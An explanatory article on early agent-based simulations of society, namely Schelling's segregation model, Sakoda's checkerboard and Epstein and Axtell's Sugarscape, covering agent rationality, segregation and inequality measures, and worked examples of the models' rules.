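# Schelling's Segregation Model and Sugarscape: Early Simulated Societies and the Rationality of Their Agents

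## Agents, rules and rational choice: background to the two models

Thomas Schelling's segregation model and Sugarscape are two early simulations of a society. In each, a researcher places many simulated individuals on a grid, gives them a few simple rules and observes the pattern that results. Schelling, an American economist, developed his model in the late 1960s. Members of two groups occupy squares of a checkerboard, and a member moves away when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. The model became famous for showing that weak preferences about neighbours can lead to strongly segregated living patterns. The Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), a summary for the year Schelling shared the economics prize, devotes a section to this result. Sugarscape appeared a generation later in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), by the social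 scientist Joshua Epstein and the computer modeller Robert Axtell. Its individuals move around a landscape and eat sugar to stay alive. Its best-known result is unequal wealth. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Societies and Virtual Violence* describes how a few individuals with sharp sight and small appetites accumulate sugar while others barely survive or die.

### Agent-based models and equations

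Schelling's segregation model and Sugarscape are both agent-based models, in which the researcher specifies simulated individuals, called agents, and how they interact, then observes the collective pattern that results. Each agent has its own state, such as its place, group or wealth, and its own way of choosing what to do. In the original versions of both models, the agents are rule-based, meaning that each applies fixed rules to what it can observe. Such models do not require a computer, and Schelling did his early experiments without one.

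The usual alternative to an agent-based model is an equation for the whole population. Suppose an epidemic reaches a town of N people, of whom S can still catch the disease and I have it now. A standard equation gives the daily change in the number of sick people as bSI/N − rI, where b is how readily the disease spreads and r is the rate of recovery. It describes the town with three totals, on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In an agent-based version, each of the N people has an address, a state of health and perhaps an opinion about vaccines. For each simulated day, the program goes through them one by one, checks whom each has met, and draws a random number to decide whether the disease passes on. Counting the sick people each day gives the epidemic curve.

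Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, grants that the two methods can yield the same curve. But the equation does not explain how individuals produce it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he points out, epidemiologists used equations to estimate how many people had to accept a vaccine. Those totals did not help with the separate problem of getting misinformed and frightened individuals to accept it. Modelling individuals has drawbacks too, since the modeller must defend a rule for each one, and a single run with random draws is only one possible history.

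Simulation also helps when individual rules are easy to state but their joint consequences are hard to work out. The checkerboard model is an example. According to VoxEU's *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive*, it can be described in a couple of paragraphs, but its properties are extremely difficult to deduce analytically.

In *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2006) describes the typical agent-based model as having agents who differ from one another, no central controller, an explicit space, interaction between neighbours, and limits on what agents know and can compute. He adds that not every model has all of these features, and Schelling's models are examples. On the checkerboard, everyone of one colour has the same preferences, so agents differ only in colour and position. In his other well-known model, the tipping model, everyone reacts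 to the mix of one shared area, and individual positions do not matter.

### How rational is an agent?

A rational agent, in the economist's sense, picks the option that ranks highest by its own consistent preferences, given what it knows. For example, a rational shopper who wants to get home estimates the wait at each till from the number of people and the contents of their trolleys, then joins the queue with the shortest estimated wait. Rationality in this sense doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so a shopper who would rather chat with a favourite cashier can rationally join the longest queue.

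Bounded rationality, an idea economists associate with Herbert Simon, is choice with limited information, foresight or computing power. A boundedly rational shopper sees only the three nearest tills and counts the people in each queue. Satisficing, also Simon's term, means taking the first option that is good enough. A satisficing shopper walks along the tills and joins the first queue with no more than two people in it. A myopic shopper responds to the queues as they stand, without anticipating that a family is about to join one or that a cashier is about to close another. A shopper can be both satisficing and myopic, because satisficing concerns when the search stops and myopia concerns how far ahead the agent looks.

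Suppose that most shoppers join the shortest queue in front of them. Queues across the whole shop end up roughly equal in length, though nobody intended it. This is an emergent pattern, a stable collective pattern that arises from local interaction and that no single agent's rule specifies. Emergence need not be mysterious. Epstein argues that every run of an agent-based program amounts to a strict logical deduction from its rules and starting conditions, so a pattern can surprise its programmer and still follow necessarily from the program.

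By these definitions, Schelling's checkerboard agents are satisficing and myopic. A discontented agent moves to the nearest vacant square that meets its minimum demand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) writes of an earlier version on a line, "Nobody in this model anticipates the movements of others." Sugarscape agents maximise rather than satisfice, since each moves to the spot with the most sugar it can see and eats there. They are also myopic, because they see only a short distance and do not plan beyond the sugar they are about to eat.

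### Measuring inequality and segregation

The Gini coefficient, which recurs in the literature on these models, measures inequality from 0, when all agents hold the same amount, to 1, when one agent holds everything. It is the sum of the absolute differences in wealth between each agent and every other agent, divided by twice the mean wealth times the square of the number of agents.

- Four agents hold 1, 1, 2 and 6 units of sugar, so the mean is 2.5.
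- The six pairs differ by 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4 units, 16 in all, or 32 if every pair counts once in each direction.
- Twice the mean times the square of four is 80, and 32/80 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4.

The Lorenz curve gives the same figure. It plots the share of all wealth that the poorest tenth, fifth, half and so on of the population own. In the example, the poorest half own a fifth of the sugar. Under perfect equality the curve would be a straight diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. In very small groups the maximum is below 1. If one of the four agents held everything, the formula would give 0.75.

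The dissimilarity index measures how unevenly two groups are spread over a set of areas. It again runs from 0 to 1, and it is the share of one group that would have to move for every area to have the same mix. The calculation compares the fraction of one group that lives in each area with the fraction of the other.

- Of 40 blue households, 30 live in the first district, 10 in the second and none in the third; 200 red households split 50, 50 and 100.
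- As fractions of each group that is 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for blue, against 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for red.
- The gaps are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and half their sum gives an index of 0.5.

If 20 of the 40 blue households moved from the first district to the third, every district would have one blue household for every five red ones.

The index can be calculated only if someone has drawn the districts. Schelling's checkerboard has no districts, only the squares around each agent, so there he used the average proportion of like neighbours. His example of a dinner table where men and women sit alternately shows how much the choice of boundary matters. If each diner is counted with one neighbour on either side, everyone is outnumbered two to one by the opposite sex. If the count includes two neighbours on either side, everyone belongs to a three-fifths majority.

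### Schelling's question

By his own account, Schelling began work on his model with pencil and paper on a flight from Chicago to Boston. The first full write-up was Schelling (1969), *Models of Segregation*, a May 1969 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked largely on defence. A six-page article with the same title, Schelling (1969), appeared that month in the *American Economic Review*. The long paper of 1971 came out in the new *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*. Apart from its preface, it is basically identical to the memorandum, according to Hegselmann (2017), *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*. A shortened version became a chapter of Schelling's best-selling book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978).

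James Sakoda, later a professor at Brown University, moved groups around a checkerboard before Schelling did. He included such a model in his 1949 dissertation and published a mature version in 1971, in the same journal as Schelling and one issue earlier. Sakoda's individuals hold positive, neutral or negative attitudes towards members of the two groups, and they take everyone on the board into account, giving less weight to people farther away. Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is, in a certain sense, an instance of Sakoda's more general one. Sakoda's article received two citations in its first ten years.

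Schelling wanted to know how much one can infer from collective segregation about the preferences of the individuals who make it up. He set aside two other causes of segregation, organised exclusion (legal or illegal) and the economic sorting of rich from poor. Economic sorting would separate black and white Americans even if nobody paid attention to colour, because colour is correlated with income. He conceded that, on moral and political grounds, the undirected choices of individuals might deserve only third place among the three causes. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an otherwise admiring online notebook entry, says the model has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans actually practised it.

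It is hard to infer motives from a map of where people live, because many motives produce the same pattern. Whites may want white neighbours, want to avoid black ones, or be able to afford streets that black families cannot. People may even like mixed streets and object only to being in the minority there. Every mixture except an exact half-and-half has a minority, so if nobody will accept being in it, the minority leaves and, in Schelling's account, complete segregation results even though no one wanted it. A group of households could restore a mixture by agreeing to move together, but without such an agreement the segregation persists because nobody will move first.

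Schelling conjectured in his short 1969 article that unorganised segregation is a system whose collective results "bear no close relation to individual intent". He thought economists should find this familiar, since the wishes of small savers may have little to do with whether their saving brings on a depression. If he was right, a segregated city may not be giving its residents what they want. Schelling observed that on maps of almost any American metropolitan area, all-white and all-black districts were easy to find, but areas where neither whites nor nonwhites exceeded about three-quarters of the population were rare. A family that preferred a mixed street therefore had very few to choose from, so where it lived is poor evidence of what it wanted.

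### Epstein and Axtell's target

Sugarscape began with an August 1992 memorandum, *Artificial Social Life*. In it, Epstein proposed to the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems in New Mexico, extending methods for simulating living populations to whole societies. He developed some of its suggestions with Axtell at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. Their book, which Brookings and MIT Press published in October 1996, was part of the 2050 Project. Through this project, Brookings, the Santa Fe Institute and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, jointly sought the conditions for a sustainable global system in the mid-twenty-first century. Sugarscape suited that purpose well because its population can outgrow its food supply.

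Epstein and Axtell criticised the actor of textbook economics, who has perfect information and unlimited computing power and maximises a fixed utility function, a numerical ranking of preferences that comes from outside the model. The definition of a rational agent requires much less, and they thought this actor bore little relation to a human being. They gave their basic agents only local information and simple rules, to find out how much of social life such limited reasoning can reproduce. Elsewhere they kept most of the textbook agent, relaxed one assumption at a time and checked whether the standard conclusion still held. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Societies* (1997) contrasted "orthodox" agents, who have infinite lives and fixed preferences, with agents who die and whose tastes change. Only the orthodox agents behaved as classical market theory predicts.

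Epstein concluded from such results that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to reach equilibrium. The case against necessity rests on a model of retirement that he and Axtell published in 1999. Some of its agents solve the full optimisation problem, some retire at a random eligible age, and some retire once most of their social network has done so. Epstein reports in *Inverse Generative Social Science* that the best fit to American data came from a mixture of 10 per cent optimisers, 5 per cent random agents and 85 per cent imitators. A mostly imitating population could therefore produce the observed timing of retirement. The fit is weaker evidence that 85 per cent of Americans imitate, because mixtures of other rules might fit as well, and Epstein holds that experiments on individuals must decide between them.

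Milton Friedman gave economists' well-known reply in 1953. Nobody supposes that people or firms solve equations, only that they behave as if they did, because those that fall short of the optimum fail. Epstein answers that a falling rock follows Newton's equations without solving them, and that people in many experiments do not even behave as if they were optimising. Imitation or random wandering could also lead to an optimum, so reaching one is not evidence of reasoning. He also argues, crediting the economist Sidney Winter among others, that if every possible choice is the best one under some utility function, no behaviour could ever count against the theory.

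Schelling's agents are a fair test of that charge. If an agent's utility jumps when its demand is met and drops slightly with every square it travels, the nearest acceptable square is its optimal choice. The same moves can therefore be described as either satisficing or maximising. The agents' lack of foresight is harder to reconcile with maximising. An agent that cared where it would be living after the next few rounds, and knew the others' demands, would take their coming moves into account. Schelling's agents never do this.

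A rule can also depart completely from rational choice and still be exact enough to test. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Epstein quotes at length, described a consumer who acts from habit, responding to any change in prices or income by choosing the affordable basket that differs least from the last one. If prices rise and then return to their original level, a textbook consumer with fixed preferences goes back to the original basket, but Arrow's consumer may well end up with a different one.

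## Schelling's tabletop experiments

Schelling ran his experiments with pencil, paper and coins, and he wanted his readers to do the same. The line of symbols he had begun on a flight did not take him far, so at home he turned to his son's coin collection. In two dimensions he got stuck on how to fit one more coin in among the others. Herbert Scarf, a mathematical economist at Yale, suggested a checkerboard with some squares left empty. Schelling later recalled, in a passage Hegselmann quotes, that he sat his twelve-year-old down across the coffee table and moved the copper and zinc coins that represented discontented individuals to squares that met those individuals' demands.

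### Seventy symbols on a line

The line in Schelling's 1971 paper consists of 35 stars and 35 zeros, each representing a person, in the order that odd and even digits appeared in a column of random numbers. Each person's neighbourhood is the four people on either side, and everyone demands that at least half of these eight neighbours be of their own kind. People near the ends of the line, who have fewer than eight neighbours, demand at least half of those they have. In the starting order, 26 people are discontented, 12 stars and 14 zeros.

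The discontented people take turns moving, from left to right. Each goes to the nearest point that meets their demand, measured by the number of symbols passed, and squeezes in between two others. The star in second place goes first, since only one of its five neighbours is a star. It passes six symbols and stops where two of the four on its left and two of the four on its right are stars. Anyone who has become content before their turn stays put, and anyone who has become discontented waits for the next round. After the first round eight people are newly discontented, and after the second everyone is content.

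By then the line consists of six solid blocks of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 symbols. The 70 people have 540 neighbours, counting each neighbour once for every person who has them, and 440 of these, or 81.5 per cent, are of the same kind, although nobody required more than half. Thirty people have no neighbour of the other kind.

Much less sorting would have satisfied everyone. If stars and zeros had alternated, singly or in pairs, everyone would have had exactly four like neighbours out of eight and nobody would have moved. Blocks of three or four would not have worked, but blocks of five would, because a person at the edge of such a block has four like neighbours on one side. Schelling's blocks were on average more than twice that long. The number of blocks determines the percentage, because each boundary between two long blocks adds 20 to the count of unlike neighbours, and the five boundaries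 account for all 100.

The movers overshoot because they head for the same few places, the spots in a random line where four of one kind happen to stand within a stretch of eight. Schelling called these spots growth nodes. Each arrival makes a node more attractive to others of its kind and less tolerable to the rest. When a group shrinks, its growth nodes become scarce faster than its members do. In one trial Schelling removed 17 of the 35 zeros by rolling a die. All 18 that remained were discontented, and one round of moves brought them together in a single block. When the two groups were equal in size, most of his trials ended with six blocks, and most of the others with five, seven or eight.

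### The checkerboard

Pieces on a board cannot squeeze in between others, so they can move only to vacant squares. Schelling found that leaving 25 to 30 per cent of the squares vacant gave the pieces fair freedom of movement. His main example has 138 pieces scattered at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, or 208 squares. A piece's neighbours are any pieces on the eight surrounding squares. If fewer than half of them are of its own kind, the piece moves to the nearest vacant square where at least half would be, with distance measured in horizontal and vertical steps.

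A board of 16 squares is enough to show one move and its consequences. S stands for a star, Z for a zero and a dot for a vacant square.

```
Start        After one move    After two moves
Z S Z Z      Z . Z Z           Z Z Z .
Z Z S .      Z Z S S           Z Z S S
Z . S S      Z . S S           Z . S S
. Z . S      . Z . S           . Z . S
```

At the start only the star in the top row is discontented, with one star among its five neighbours. The nearest vacancy is two squares straight down, but there the star would still be discontented, with two stars and four zeros around it. The next nearest, at the right-hand end of the second row, is three steps away and has three stars and two zeros around it, so the star moves there. This makes the zero in the top right corner discontented, because it had one zero and one star beside it and now has one zero and two stars. That zero moves two squares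 left into the square the star left, where four of its five neighbours are zeros. Now every piece is content. The star's move, and the move it forced on a zero that had been content, raised the share of like neighbours from 28 out of 46 (61 per cent) to 38 out of 50 (76 per cent).

On Schelling's own board, 43 pieces were discontented at the start, 25 stars and 18 zeros. On average, 53 per cent of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46 per cent of a star's were stars. He moved the discontented pieces, working from the centre outwards, until no piece was discontented. The averages rose to five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars. The number of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind rose from 13 to 54, or from about 10 to about 40 per cent of all pieces.

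He then played the same starting board again from the top left corner downwards. This time the average piece's neighbourhood, counting the piece itself, was 90 per cent its own colour. Schelling concluded that the order of moves greatly affects the particular outcome but not its character. This fairly describes how the boards look, but changing only the order raised the share of pieces with no neighbour of the other colour from two-fifths to two-thirds. He also conceded that, working "by hand and eye", he had never kept strictly to an exact order.

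### Other demands, other numbers

Schelling then varied the demands, the group sizes and the neighbourhood size. He warned that his samples were "too small, so far, to allow serious generalizations", and offered his results as hypotheses. He thought that comparisons between boards might carry over to the real world, but that the percentages themselves were unlikely to.

Later writers most often quote Schelling's result on how segregation rises with the strength of the demand. When both groups are equally large and want about one-third of their neighbours to be like themselves, there are fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, which Schelling called slight segregation. When they want half or more, the ratio is upwards of four to one. He gave three reasons for the steep rise. A higher demand makes more pieces discontented at the start. Each piece that moves settles among more of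 its own kind, and so becomes a like neighbour to more pieces. Each move also makes more of the previously content pieces discontented.

Later accounts make this finding sharper than he reported. According to *Combining segregation and integration* (2014), Schelling showed that the pattern stays random-like for demands below one-third and converges to global segregation from one-third upwards. *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics* (2009) credits him with much the same threshold. His paper reports no threshold, only a rapid rise in segregation as demands increase from about 35 to 50 per cent, on a few boards that he played by hand. His "one-third" was also approximate, because neighbours come in whole numbers. The rule required one like neighbour out of four or fewer and two out of five or more.

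One group can be much more demanding than the other without ending up much more segregated. On a board with 77 zeros and 72 stars, the stars were nearly twice as demanding, but the zeros finished with two like neighbours for every unlike one and the stars with 2.5. The two ratios have to be close because every contact between a star and a zero counts once for each side. They can differ only if the members of one group have more neighbours in total, and here the stars averaged 5.35 neighbours and the zeros 4.55. When Schelling drew boundaries around the two territories, he found 17 per cent of the stars' land vacant and 37 per cent of the zeros'. The more demanding group had ended up more densely packed, although no agent cared about crowding. He doubted that this was very relevant to real housing, where incomes, family sizes and the cost of space strongly influence density.

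Minorities also cluster. When there were two stars to every zero and everyone wanted only two neighbours of the same kind, the zeros started with one like neighbour for every two unlike ones and ended with two for every one. Schelling explained the extreme case by imagining zeros entering an area of only stars, one at a time. The first has nobody to join, the second can only join the first, and each later arrival who wants any company goes to the same place. They end up in one cluster, and if it grows dense enough, the stars around it begin to leave. He also tried a milder version with five stars to every zero, in which each of the 15 zeros wanted just two other zeros in a neighbourhood of 24 squares. The zeros finished with nearly half of their neighbours like themselves, or almost three-quarters counting only the eight nearest squares.

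In another variant, each piece wants three neighbours of its own kind among the eight surrounding squares and does not mind whether the other group or empty space fills the rest. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours ended up alike, and 38 per cent of pieces had no opposite neighbour, about the same as when each piece wanted half its neighbours to be of its own kind. This is partly because some 30 per cent of the squares are vacant, so a piece has between five and six neighbours on average, and three of its own kind already make up about half. Even so, the result supports Schelling's warning about inferring motives from a map.

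Schelling also tried agents who want integration. In one trial each accepted between three and six like neighbours out of eight, and in another each preferred exactly five and ranked other numbers by their distance from five. These boards took many more moves to settle, and he thought it likely that more agents would remain unsatisfied. The results were as patterned as the segregated boards. Because there were fewer zeros than stars, the pieces had to arrange themselves so that stars could share the zeros, which sometimes formed long lines instead of clumps. Empty patches appeared in the middle of areas that one colour had settled densely, because agents there had no contact with the other colour, and neither colour moved back in. Decades later, in a passage that Hegselmann quotes, Schelling complained that readers knew his model from the abridged 1978 book and that he had never seen a reference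 to his results on people who prefer neighbours of the opposite type.

### What the agents know and want

Schelling's agents judge a place only by the squares next to it, but a discontented agent will check one vacancy after another, however distant, until it finds one that will do. Moving costs nothing, and no landlord turns agents away. All members of a group have the same demand about their neighbors, and none remembers earlier moves or expects later ones.

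Schelling saw that his agents' lack of foresight can make them travel further than necessary. A person on the line who wants four like neighbours could stop among three, knowing that a fourth would soon arrive and stay. His agents cannot reason this way, but restricting their movement can lead to a similar result. Suppose members of a small minority may travel only a limited distance, and may settle for three like neighbours out of eight if four are out of reach. They then gather in small clusters nearby, the clusters grow, and everyone ends up with the half they wanted after a shorter journey than if travel were unrestricted. In this setting, agents do better with fewer options, provided that the restriction applies to all of them.

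The agents' goals are harder to identify, since the same moves fit both satisficing and maximising. Hegselmann shows this with two utility functions. The first is a step function on which all acceptable places are equally good, so an agent maximises by moving to any of them. The second keeps rising with each additional like neighbour above the demand, but the agent satisfices, accepting any place that reaches a fixed aspiration level. Hegselmann therefore objects to the common remark that Schelling's agents are simply satisficers.

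How one should judge the outcome depends on how the agents' preferences are described. With a step utility, a star surrounded by stars is as well off as one with half of its neighbours alike, so segregation on the board neither helps nor harms anyone. If utility keeps rising with the share of like neighbours, most agents are better off in the segregated pattern than in a mixed one. If people like mixed neighbourhoods and refuse only to be in the minority, segregation leaves them worse off, and Schelling pointed out that only 40 of the 70 people on his line had any neighbour of the other kind. The rule doesn't specify how agents feel about neighbourhoods that already meet their demands, so the moves alone cannot show that nobody wanted the segregation, as summaries of the model often claim.

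Schelling also did not specify what an agent does if two acceptable squares are equally near, or if no square is acceptable. Hegselmann has the agent choose by lottery in the first case and stay where it is in the second. In teaching notes from 1972, Schelling considered dropping contentment, so that every agent compares all the vacant squares and moves to the best one if it beats its own. That rule is clearly maximising, and it keeps agents moving after agents who demanded only that half their neighbours be like them would have stopped. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) presents a game-theoretic version in which agents choose their locations strategically and end up in patterns very similar to Schelling's.

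### Sakoda's checkerboard

James Sakoda's agents maximise from the start. Sakoda was a Japanese American psychology student when the United States government detained the Japanese population of the West Coast in 1942. He spent the war in the camps, where he worked as a paid field researcher for a University of California study. His 1949 dissertation analyses relations between administrators and inmates at the Minidoka camp in Idaho. A five-page appendix describes how he put red and black checkers on a six-by-six board and moved them by hand, one square at a time. In one round each checker approached the nearest of its own colour, and in the next it withdrew from the other colour. The checkers formed two clusters with a gap between them, and Sakoda suggested that ghettos and factions might form in the same way. Hegselmann dates the idea to the spring of 1948, when Sakoda was at Harvard, about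 two decades before Schelling's memorandum.

The version Sakoda published in 1971 ran on a computer. Two groups of six pieces move on an eight-by-eight board. An attitude matrix records how members of each group feel about their own group and the other, usually +1 for liking, 0 for indifference and −1 for dislike. An agent calculates the value of a square by adding up its attitudes to all the other pieces on the board, each divided by the square root of the distance to that piece. A liked piece four squares away counts half as much as one next door. When its turn comes, an agent compares the neighbouring squares and moves to the one with the highest value, or stays if none is better. Sakoda's agents therefore consider the whole board but can normally move only one step, whereas Schelling's consider only the eight squares around a position but may cross the board when they move.

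Changing the matrix affects how the simulated society develops. Sakoda named his settings after social situations, including "crossroads" (+1 for one's own group, 0 for the other), "mutual suspicion" (0 and −1) and "segregation" (+1 and −1). Mutual suspicion and segregation produce about the same final clusters through quite different processes.

Hegselmann uses the attitude matrix to show how close Sakoda's model is to Schelling's. If agents in the segregation setting count only the eight surrounding squares, weight them equally, and satisfice instead of maximising, a square's value is the number of like neighbours minus the number of unlike ones. An agent that accepts any square with a value of at least zero then wants at least half its neighbours to be like itself, as Schelling's agents do. The crossroads setting, with an aspiration level of three, reproduces the agents who want three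 like neighbours and ignore the rest. Hegselmann says that whether Schelling's model is an instance of Sakoda's depends on what one regards as essential. It is an instance if the essential feature is the attitude matrix, but not if the distance weighting or the maximising is essential.

By 2016 Google Scholar listed 198 citations of Sakoda's article, compared with 3,440 of Schelling's article of the same year and 6,440 of Schelling's 1978 book. Hegselmann argues that the main obstacle was technical. A reader could play Schelling's game with coins in minutes, but a single run of Sakoda's would have taken a person hours, because every possible move required a sum over all the other pieces. Sakoda's model needed a computer like his IBM 1130, which cost at least $32,280 and had no screen, so users could only print the board cycle by cycle. Few social scientists could program, and those who could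 mostly did statistics. Sakoda put his own effort into a programming language for social scientists, and his list of talks includes only one on the checkerboard model.

When affordable computers with screens arrived in the 1980s, newcomers programmed Schelling's model because it was the one they had heard of. A 1982 article in the computer magazine *BYTE* printed the complete code for a version of it. Hegselmann also attributes the model's fame partly to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of eminent scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Schelling was already a prominent nuclear strategist, and segregation was a pressing political issue. Eminence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most scholars now associate Schelling's tipping model with the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Hegselmann finds no misconduct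 by anyone, since Schelling had no way of finding an appendix to Sakoda's unpublished dissertation and Sakoda could not have come across Schelling's RAND memorandum.

Later work has repeated the misattribution. Epstein and Axtell, introducing Sugarscape in 1996, traced the first concerted attempts at agent-based modelling in social science to Schelling, and according to Hegselmann their book does not mention Sakoda. *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model* (2009) suggests that the first agent-based simulation in social science may have been Schelling moving pawns on a chessboard.

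## Sugarscape with one resource: movement, survival and wealth

The first agents in Sugarscape need only food. Unlike Schelling's agents, they have no groups and no preferences about who lives beside them. Epstein and Axtell give them one resource, sugar, which grows on the landscape, and one rule for finding it. Trade and social rules come in later chapters of their book.

### The landscape

The landscape is a grid of 50 by 50 squares. It wraps around, so an agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Each square has a current level of sugar and a capacity, which is the most sugar it can hold. Capacities range from 0 to 4 and form two hills that peak at 4, with a valley between them and a desert of sugarless squares around them. At the start every square is full.

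Epstein and Axtell describe this terrain without giving a formula. Lawson and Park (2000), in *Asynchronous Time Evolution in an Artificial Society Mode*, use one that appears to match it. On a 50 by 50 grid, a square x columns and y rows from the centre of a hill gets 4·exp(−(x/15)² − (y/15)²) units of capacity from that hill, and the contributions of the two hills are added. One hill is centred a quarter of the way along both sides of the grid, and the other three-quarters of the way. Halfway between the centres, capacity is about 2 units, about half that at the peaks.

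Sugar grows back by a fixed amount, a, at each step until the square is full:

new sugar = min(s + a, capacity)

Here s is the sugar already on the square. All squares regrow at the same rate, so with a = 1 an empty peak square takes four steps to refill and an empty square of capacity 1 takes one. Epstein and Axtell also use an infinite a, which refills every square immediately.

### The agents and the movement rule

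Each agent starts on a random square with a random metabolism, vision and supply of sugar. Its metabolism is the amount of sugar it burns per step, from 1 to 4 units. Its vision is the number of squares it can see in each direction, from 1 to 6. Its starting supply is between 5 and 25 units. Metabolism and vision never change, but the agent can accumulate sugar without limit. An agent that runs out of sugar dies.

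At every step each agent applies movement rule M:

1. Look north, south, east and west as far as vision permits. Diagonal squares are invisible.
2. Among the squares that no other agent occupies, including its own, find the largest amount of sugar.
3. If several squares offer that amount, choose the nearest, and choose at random between equally near ones.
4. Move there and collect all the sugar.

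The agents move one at a time, and the program shuffles their order at every step because a fixed order would introduce a bias. The written rules leave gaps. Kehoe (2015) translated them into a formal mathematical language in *The Specification of Sugarscape* and found that they don't specify when in a step the agents burn their sugar. Kehoe has them burn it at the start of the step, while *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape*, a supplement to a mathematical paper on such models, has them burn it after the harvest. An agent with 3 units left and a metabolism of 4 can survive if it harvests a full peak square first, but it won't have enough sugar if it has to burn first.

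Take an agent with a vision of 3, a metabolism of 2 and 10 units of sugar. It emptied its own square on the previous step, and one unit has grown back. The other squares it can see hold these amounts:

| Direction | 1 square away | 2 squares away | 3 squares away |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 3 | 0 (occupied) |
| East | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| South | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| West | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two best vacant squares hold 3 units each. One is two squares north of the agent and the other is three squares east. The agent moves to the northern one because it is nearer, collects 3 units, burns 2 and ends the step with 11. Its new square drops to 0 and will hold 1 unit at the next step. The square three to the north held 4 units until another agent, whose turn came earlier, took them. If this agent had moved first, it would have finished with 12.

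If it had stayed where it was, it would have collected 1 unit and had a net loss of 1. When a = 1, an agent that stands still collects 1 unit per step, so only agents with a metabolism of 1 can survive without moving. The others must keep moving or use up their savings.

### Who survives

When sugar regrows instantly, the agents gather on the hills and soon stop moving. An agent with a vision of 1 may reach a square of capacity 2 whose four neighbours have no greater capacity. Its own square refills at every step, and agents choose the nearest of the best squares they can see, so it stays there permanently, even if a peak lies a few squares uphill. Agents move more when sugar grows back at only one unit per step, according to *Sugarscape* (Quinqueton, 2004), a set of lecture slides that reports the figures from this chapter of the book.

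Slow growback also kills many agents. A landscape's carrying capacity is the number of agents it can keep alive in the long run. In Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, a textbook version of the model, the population falls from 400 agents to about 250. Quinqueton also gives a carrying capacity of about 250 for the original model.

Average vision among the agents rises from 3.5 to 4.1, and average metabolism falls from 2.5 to 1.8. The starting averages come from random draws of 1 to 6 for vision and 1 to 4 for metabolism. No agent's vision or metabolism changes, and in this version agents have no children, so the averages shift only because some agents die. According to the notes in NetLogo, a modelling program that comes with a version of Sugarscape, short-sighted agents cannot find the better squares and agents with a high metabolism cannot support themselves.

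High metabolism is a more severe handicap than poor vision. No square ever holds more than 4 units, so an agent with a metabolism of 4 can never add to its starting sugar, and it breaks even only if it lands on a full peak square at every step. Poor vision is fatal mainly in a bad location. The landscape has 305 barren squares whose neighbours are also barren, and an agent with a vision of 1 that starts on one of them sees nothing worth moving to and starves there. About one in fifty random newcomers starts this way.

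Carrying capacity depends on the agents as well as on the land. The landscape that sustains 250 agents could support several times as many frugal ones, because each fertile square could feed one motionless agent with a metabolism of 1 indefinitely. The 250 survivors eat 1.8 units each, or about 450 units per step. Much of the potential growth never happens, because sugar stops growing on a full square and an agent can empty only one square per step. Quinqueton notes that carrying capacity varies with average metabolism and rises slightly with vision.

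### Waves

In another run, all the agents start in a block in the lower left corner. LibreTexts' *Migration and Wave Behavior* describes how they rush to the nearer hill, which cannot feed them all, and quickly strip it. The agents with the longest vision cross the valley towards the other hill, leaving a stripe of squares with no sugar behind them. The rest do not follow until the sugar there has regrown, so the agents travel north-east in separate waves. Vision and the speed of growback affect how clearly the waves appear. *Sugarscape Leicester*, a guide to Iain Weaver's NetLogo version, uses the same corner start but allows a vision of up to 10 and slows the growback.

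Epstein and Axtell emphasise that the waves travel diagonally, although rule M lets an agent move only north, south, east or west. An agent at the front has empty squares to its south and west, where the crowd has just been, and fuller ones to its north and east. It may go north on one turn and east on the next, and because many agents do this in an interwoven pattern, the front advances north-east. The claim that no individual can take this heading holds only for a single step, since an agent can easily end up north-east of where it began after two. Nevertheless, the agents travel as a group and in a particular direction without any rule instructing them to do so.

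### Seasons

Under the seasonal rule, the top half of the grid starts in summer and the bottom half in winter, and the two halves swap seasons at fixed intervals. Sugar grows at the normal rate in summer and several times more slowly in winter, when a square might gain one unit every eight steps instead of every step.

Agents then respond differently depending on their random endowments. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023) repeated the book's experiment in *Replacing Sugarscape* and described three groups. Agents with long sight migrate to the summer half. Agents with short sight and a low metabolism stay through the winter on what little grows, which Epstein and Axtell call hibernation. Agents with short sight and a high metabolism scavenge for leftovers and are the most likely to die.

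All three groups follow rule M, which does not mention seasons. By Lawson and Park's formula, the centre of each hill is twelve or thirteen squares from the other half of the grid, so an agent there with a vision of 6 cannot see the half where it is summer. It repeatedly moves to the square in view with the most sugar, and some of these moves take it over the border. Longer vision helps because it gives the agent more squares to choose from when most hold little sugar. "Migration" and "hibernation" accurately describe how the population moves, but the agents do not choose a destination or decide to wait.

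### Pollution

Harvesting and eating sugar can also cause pollution. The pollution on a square rises by a fixed multiple of the sugar an agent harvests there, plus another fixed multiple of the sugar it eats. Agents then rank squares by sugar ÷ (1 + pollution) instead of by sugar alone.

If both multiples are 1, an agent with a metabolism of 2 that collects 4 units from a clean peak square leaves 6 units of pollution. Once the square has refilled, its score is 4/7, or about 0.57. A clean square with one unit of sugar scores 1, so a single visit makes a peak less attractive than the poorest clean, fertile land. In Epstein and Axtell's run, agents abandon the polluted hills and crowd into other areas, where competition for sugar becomes much fiercer.

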